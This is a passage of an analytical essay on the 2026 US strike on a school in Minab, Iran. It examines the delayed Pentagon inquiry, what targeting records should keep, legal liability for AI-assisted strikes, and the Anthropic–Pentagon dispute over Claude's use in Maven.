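Analysts can also come under pressure to report that a strike succeeded. After US aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, President Trump said that they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked DIA assessment found that the strikes had delayed the programme by only months, while Hegseth cited other reports of severe damage and a delay of years, as Just Security recounts. Cohen reports that the assessment angered the White House and Hegseth, and that the DIA's director later lost his job. The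 early evidence was disputed, so the DIA may have been too pessimistic, but these events gave analysts a reason to hesitate before reporting bad news.

### The inquiry into the Minab strike

The first two stages of the damage assessment were complete within a week of the strike on the school and indicated that the United States was responsible. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Trump first publicly blamed Iran, then said he was uncertain, and then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings. The New York Times reported in March that officials had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software caused the mistake. In a letter, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). Central Command declined to comment while the investigation was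 pending.

A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted the findings in April. On 19 May, however, Cooper still described the investigation as "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). A month later, the Senate's draft defence bill included a restriction on three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget, intended to obtain details of the strike (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike*, 2026). In the July letter published by Senator Schiff's office, Democrats demanded by 20 July the unredacted report, a public version and a plan to prevent a repeat.

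By early July, nobody had asked the DIA for the third stage of the damage assessment. Cohen's sources said omitting it after such a noteworthy strike was unprecedented, and one said leaders feared another embarrassment like the nuclear assessment. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, because agencies with a role in the strike should not investigate it. The official also said the delay since April was needed to examine failures going back years.

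The official's concern about independence is reasonable, because the wrong label was in the DIA's database and the agency would have been judging its own work. But the DIA could have supplied evidence while someone else decided who was at fault. The official's explanation also doesn't justify keeping the interviews from other commanders. According to the sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the service members had said, although US forces were still striking Iran and could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. The command that carried out the strike had also commissioned the inquiry and was holding the report, which weakens the independence the official was defending.

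After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month. More than four months after the Minab strike, Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us." He later conceded that a US mistake was possible but doubted that any report could be conclusive. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school might be AI-generated.

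A United Nations fact-finding mission published its findings in September, before the Pentagon had released anything. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and a sports facility and that both attacks were war crimes. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, adds that the mission rejected the possibility that a weapon meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. That agrees with the press accounts that US forces aimed at the building because they believed it was military.

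In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not published the report by 26 November.

### What a usable record contains

The strike that killed al-Rawi shows how little an investigator can learn without records. Soon afterwards, Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped identify threats in that night's operation. Two years later, a military spokesperson told Airwars that there was "no indication" AI was used in the targeting, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the officer had described. If the command had no way of knowing, the lack of any indication is little evidence that AI wasn't used,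 because its use may not have been recorded.

For a language model, the record would need to include at least the following:

| What to keep | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| The model's name, version and settings | Which other targets the same system worked on |
| The full prompt, including instructions the user didn't see | Whether the question assumed that the building was military |
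| The sources it retrieved, with their dates | Whether it had the analyst's note from 2019 or only the old entry |
| The exact text on the screen | Whether "probably" was missing before anyone read it |
| Each warning, and who dismissed it | Whether the software gave no warning or an officer overrode one |
| How long each file was open | The most time anyone could have spent reading it |
| The approver's reasons, written before the strike | Which facts the approver relied on |

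Records need to include the model's answers as well as the prompt and version, because the model may answer differently the next time or, like Claude, no longer be in Maven. Records of 13,000 targets would fit on a memory stick, since at two megabytes per target they would take up 26 gigabytes.

Detailed records have drawbacks. Staff who expect an inquiry may write the same safe reason for every approval, and a log of prompts and sources would be valuable to an enemy. That is a reason to restrict access to the log, but someone outside the command still needs a copy, or the people under investigation will control the evidence.

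The then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that the agency had a standard label for intelligence products generated by AI. An investigator could learn from such a label that AI contributed, but not necessarily what someone asked it or which sources it used. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme is among the bill's cybersecurity provisions, so it may deal more with security flaws than with wrongly identified buildings.

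The public does not know whether Maven keeps the prompts, answers and dismissed warnings for each target. Even Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* that Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person always takes part in approving strikes. He added that he was not looking for that level of detail.

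## Who is responsible, and what the rules require of the human

After a wrongful strike, the state, the commander, the person who approved the strike, the analyst who worked on the target file, and the company that built the software may all come under legal scrutiny, but the legal questions differ for each. A state may owe compensation even if none of its soldiers committed a crime, and an officer may have neglected a duty without committing a war crime. Rona points out in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) that not every violation of the rules of armed conflict is a war crime.

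| Who | What an accuser has to show | What reliance on a model changes |
|---|---|---|
| State | Its forces carried out the attack, and the attack broke a rule | Little, unless the rule excuses reasonable mistakes |
| Commander or approver, for a war crime | Intent and knowledge, or in some courts recklessness | A wrong summary can make a false belief sincere; a dismissed warning can show awareness of the risk |
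| Commander, for a subordinate's crime | The subordinate committed a crime, and the commander knew or should have known and failed to act | Nothing to answer for if no subordinate had a criminal state of mind |
| Approver or analyst, for neglect | A duty, awareness of it, and a failure to perform it | The outcome depends on what the person could have checked |
| Developer | A defect or missing warning that helped cause the harm; for a crime, deliberate assistance | Without logs, nobody can connect the output to the strike |

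### From the state to the software company

A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations. Soldiers act for the state, so it can't escape responsibility by showing that an officer trusted a program, just as it couldn't if the officer had trusted a bad map. Most cases don't require proof of intent. A responsible state owes reparation, which can include compensation.

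The difficulty is proving the breach. In the United States' view, an attack satisfies the rule of distinction if the commander reasonably and in good faith believes the target is lawful. If a model restates a 2014 record as a confident sentence in the present tense, the commander's belief may look more reasonable than if the commander had seen the record itself. On that view, a convincing enough mistake could mean that there was no breach of distinction, and so no state liability for one.

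The duty to take precautions limits this defence. Just Security treats failure to verify a target as a separate violation, regardless of what anyone believed about the building. The dispute is then over whether a proper check was feasible, and fast search tools make it harder to claim that it was not.

Criminal responsibility depends partly on what a particular person had in mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, most crimes require intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, holding that recklessness could be enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians.

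Suppose a commander approves 1,000 targets, knowing from past checks that about 1% of such files are wrong. The commander can expect about ten wrong strikes but doesn't know which ten. To prove intent, a prosecutor has to show what the commander believed about a particular building, but if recklessness is enough, the prosecutor can argue that the commander knew of the risk and skipped a half-hour check that would have reduced it. Some errors are unavoidable in any large campaign, so a known error rate can't be enough for guilt. Much depends on how quick and easy the skipped check would have been.

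A commander can also answer for crimes committed by subordinates. On the question of knowledge, the Rome Statute requires only that a military commander should have known about the crime. Just Security describes the test for civilian superiors, which is harder to meet because they must have known about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to it. In either case, a subordinate must have committed a crime, so if everyone below the commander sincerely believed a false entry, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented.

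US military law has a lesser offence that fits mistakes better, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The prosecution must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. It does not have to show that anyone meant to hit a civilian object. An analyst could be guilty of this for giving an old entry a new review date without looking for new evidence, but probably not for missing an error after checking every source the office provided.

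Developers are the hardest to hold liable. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a US military contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. The case was about a helicopter's escape hatch, and it is unclear what a precise specification for a language model would look like, because nobody can list everything it may write. The requirement to warn is easier to apply. For example, a company that knows its model tends to drop words like "probably" should tell the buyer. Even if this defense fails, a claimant has to show that the model's output contributed to the strike, which is impossible if nobody kept the output.

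### Is there an accountability gap?

Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does if nobody could predict or control it. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Decision-support systems need a different version of the argument, because a person approves the strike. The worry is that a linguist, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each make a small mistake or accept someone else's, and none of them has the knowledge that a crime requires.

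Sceptics reply that the state remains liable, and that armed forces rarely punished honest mistakes before AI either. Four earlier cases support them.

| Strike | What the United States paid | What happened to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | $61.8 million to the families in a 1996 settlement, without admitting liability | No discipline |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | $4.5 million to the victims and $28 million for the building | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six |
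| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Condolence payments and money for rebuilding | Administrative discipline for 16 people, no criminal charges |
| Kabul, 2021 | An offer of condolence payments | No discipline |

The sceptics are right that the gap is old. Their point about state liability is weaker in practice, because no court can automatically hear a claim against the United States, and Iran waited eight years for its settlement. However, state liability was already this weak in 1988.

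AI can still make the old gap in criminal responsibility matter more. A faster force makes more mistakes unless its error rate falls, and if nobody intended them, criminal law may not cover any. The software also changes what people know, and guilt depends on knowledge. An analyst who reads "last photographed in 2014" knows that the information needs checking, but may not realize this after reading only "the site serves as a naval supply store."

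A model can also leave an approver unable to claim ignorance. If it finds a note saying that a site has become a school and displays it to the approver, a log can prove that the approver was shown the note. This gives officers who fear prosecution a reason not to run the search. A force could remove that reason by requiring the search for every fixed target, so that skipping it would itself be a breach of duty.

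### Blame and the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in the 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The operator is the person nearest the accident but may have had little control over what happened.

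One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led them to think it was closed. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. A message such as "no problems found" on a targeting screen can mislead an approver in the same way if it means only that a search has finished.

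Suppose a commander gives one officer 400 targets to approve in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If the officer approves a school as a target, an inquiry will find the officer's name on the approval but may not find out who decided that 400 was a reasonable number. An officer who had no independent evidence and no time to look for it failed two of the five tests for judgment before the shift began, and the person who arranged the work is responsible for that failure.

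Elish's argument doesn't excuse every operator. Some people near an accident had the evidence and ignored it, and an officer who expects never to answer for a mistake has less reason to look carefully. Investigators should ask what the person could have done differently, then ask the same of the people who set the pace, bought the software and cut the staff.

The law itself can shift blame to lower-ranking people. Article 92 applies only to uniformed service members, so it does not cover a defence secretary, a civilian analyst at an intelligence agency or an engineer at a software company, although each may have had more influence over the conditions than the officer who typed in the coordinates. It does cover generals, so a prosecutor could charge senior officers under it.

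### The legal arguments over Minab

The strike on the school in Minab raises three separate questions: whether the United States broke the law, whether anyone committed a war crime, and, if so, who. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) address the first in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* and accountability in its sequel, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

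The case for a breach is strong. The building was a school, and the attackers had aimed at it. The fence, the playground and years of satellite images count against the American defence of reasonable belief, and staff could have checked this evidence at little risk long before the war. Just Security finds it difficult to reconcile a file years out of date with the duty to do everything feasible. Human Rights Watch concluded in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Lawfare adds that failing to update no-strike lists could itself breach the law.

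A second breach may have occurred within minutes of the first. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first, and that the second missile struck that room. If staff had programmed all three missiles in advance and nobody looked again between strikes, the duty of constant care is in question. If someone did look, investigators need to know what that person saw. This matters whether or not a language model was involved, but when software assembles and releases a plan as a package, there are fewer moments at which anyone would naturally look.

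*The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) lists questions for the investigation. The case also raises the question of why Iran placed a school beside a base, since Iran, like any defender, had a duty to keep civilians away from military sites where feasible. A defender's failure to do so does not release an attacker from the duty to check what a building is.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, three independent experts appointed under the Human Rights Council, went further than finding a breach. Its September report concludes that there are "reasonable grounds" for treating the US strike on the school as a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians or civilian objects (A/HRC/63/61, para. 126, quoted in Opinio Juris, *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis*, 2026). *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026)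 reports that the mission found no evidence of military use of the school at the time and concluded that the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs for a conviction. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and video, but the United States did not answer its requests for information, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). It therefore had little direct evidence of what the officers involved knew. The mission acknowledges the missing American evidence in paragraph 126. It cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). AP reports that courts might eventually use the mission's findings.

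Classifying the strike as indiscriminate is open to challenge. An attack is normally indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be. But the mission also found that the school building was the intended point of impact. Someone who carefully aims at the wrong building seems to have made a different kind of error from someone who fires into a town at random. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the mission's reasoning as a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. An article in Opinio Juris calls the analysis unconvincing, although it treats as beyond doubt that both the United States and Israel committed war crimes during the conflict.

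Just Security reached a different conclusion in March, partly because it considered a different crime, "intentionally" directing an attack at a civilian object. It found that an error from an old database entry falls well short of intent if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. The US war crimes statute would also be hard to use, since it covers intentional killing and serious injury but excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

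That analysis appeared before CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated information. If the report is right, the commanders knew they were relying on old data, which moves the case from negligence towards recklessness. The report doesn't show that they knew about the school. A warning that thousands of entries may be out of date is much less specific than a note that children are playing in the yard. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further than this evidence supports. It accepts that failed precautions are not in themselves a war crime, but argues that these failures were so apparent that it would be hard to claim the targeting staff did not at least consciously accept the risk. Whether they did depends on what each of them saw, and the evidence of that is in interviews that Central Command has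 restricted to a few officers.

On the public evidence, the state's breach is well supported, a war crime is arguable, and dereliction of duty is the most realistic charge against an individual. That charge poorly fits the analyst who recorded in 2019 that the site had become a school, unless the analyst also had a duty to correct the target database. It better fits the commanders, if CNN's sources are right that they bypassed the warnings. There is little basis for a case against a developer, because nobody has established that a language model processed or produced anything about the school. Just Security's concern that AI may have "laundered" the old label, by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence, remains a hypothesis.

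The legal theory matters beyond Minab because it affects what an officer risks by approving targets from a machine's list without looking at them. The officer risks prosecution for a war crime if recklessly failing to verify a target can make a precise strike an indiscriminate attack, but mostly risks a reprimand if the crime requires knowledge that the target is civilian.

The administration rejects the mission's findings. The State Department told CNN that it did not consider the report credible and pointed out that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council in February 2025. The Pentagon said only that its investigation was continuing. International law obliges states to investigate credible allegations of this kind and to prosecute where appropriate. Just Security also infers a duty to publish the results, which goes beyond the rule it cites. But without publication,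 outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has met its duty to investigate. The mission also called for full compensation, UN News reports in *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is poorly suited to giving the public the quick clarity it wants after civilians die. Minab supports this argument, because whether it was a mistake or a crime depends mostly on what people knew.

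### What the written rules ask for

The best-known American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Since the 2024 defence act, Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days.

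Most decision-support systems fall outside DoD Directive 3000.09 because they are not weapons. Maven can propose a building as a target and rank it, but a person approves the strike and a separate aircraft or missile carries it out. The directive does mention finding, cueing and prioritising targets, but only as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. The same function can therefore be covered when it is built into a missile but not when it runs on a planner's laptop, although the planner's version may affect far more strikes.

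Other texts are broader, but vaguer.

| Text | Does it cover decision support? | What it asks of people | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI principles, 2020 | Yes | Appropriate judgment and care; staff remain responsible | No, internal policy |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Yes | Clear human responsibility | No |
| UK defence AI policy, 2022 | Yes | Clear responsibility, with defined means of human control | No, internal policy |
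| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Yes, expressly | Training to understand the system's limits and reduce automation bias | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | Yes | Compliance with international law throughout the system's life | No |

The political declaration, which more than 50 states have endorsed, comes closest to addressing rubber-stamping because it mentions automation bias. But training against this bias would not have helped the reviewers of the Belgrade target, because the databases they trusted were wrong. The law of armed conflict, by contrast, binds everyone in the table. Its duty to verify applies whether the information comes from a language model, a clerk or a map.

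In UK targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out, as Summers explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026). A lawful strike may still divide a coalition or lose the cooperation of a local community whose intelligence the force relies on. No rule settles whether to accept those risks, so someone has to take responsibility for the decision. A system that displays "lawful" beside a target addresses only the legal question, but an officer in a hurry could take the label to mean that the strike should go ahead.

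International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. In Geneva, a group of government experts has worked on a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. The group's draft concerned weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Its mandate runs to a review conference in November 2026, and because it works by consensus, one state can block a result. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of principles that included human responsibility, but the United States and China did not.

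Bills in Congress have a similar focus. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. An officer who approves a machine's list after glancing at each name would satisfy that requirement. The House committee's proposed programme for reporting AI incidents might do more to improve oversight of decision-support systems, if it covers targeting errors.

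### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that removed Claude from Maven involved the same gap. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use.

Pentagon officials argued that existing law and policy already govern both subjects, that they did not intend to use Claude for either, and that a private supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without people, and that surveillance law has not kept up with what AI can infer from data the government can legally buy. Each had a reasonable point. Elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how a country fights. But a manufacturer may know better than its customer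 what its product can't safely do, and companies are normally free to decline a contract.

The two sides failed to agree by the 27 February deadline. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Claude was still in Maven when the war with Iran began the next day.

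Anthropic sued in March in San Francisco and Washington. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different statute while it considered the case. Both orders were interim, so neither settled whether the government had acted lawfully. The litigation had limited effect on targeting because the Pentagon had moved all of Maven's work to other models by September.

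Neither of Anthropic's restrictions prevented a model from summarising the intelligence, ranking the targets and drafting the justification for each, provided that a person approved the strike. The Pentagon and Anthropic could both have kept all their public promises without making the school in Minab any safer. To that extent, Dorsey's criticism that red lines against autonomous weapons divert attention from decision-support tools is fair, but it isn't a reason to drop the red lines.

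### Approval and control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports. The Pentagon says publicly that people make the final decision, as Admiral Cooper promised in March.

Both positions can be true, because the Pentagon describes who decides, while the witnesses discussed whether that person's decision controls anything. An officer with 72 seconds and one line of text does make the final decision. To answer the witnesses, the Pentagon would have to publish information such as how many targets each approver handles, how long they spend on each, and how many planted errors they catch. It could publish ranges if it feared that exact figures would tell an enemy too much.

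Summers argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while targeting at machine speed, and that they should redesign oversight instead of abandoning it. Summers proposes that allied governments agree now, before the systems are fully integrated, on which judgments people must make. A list of these judgments would be more practical than another general principle because an inquiry could check a force's conduct against it. It would still need limits on workload. None of the policies in the table sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or a maximum number of targets for one person, so a force could reserve every important judgment for people without giving them enough time to make it.
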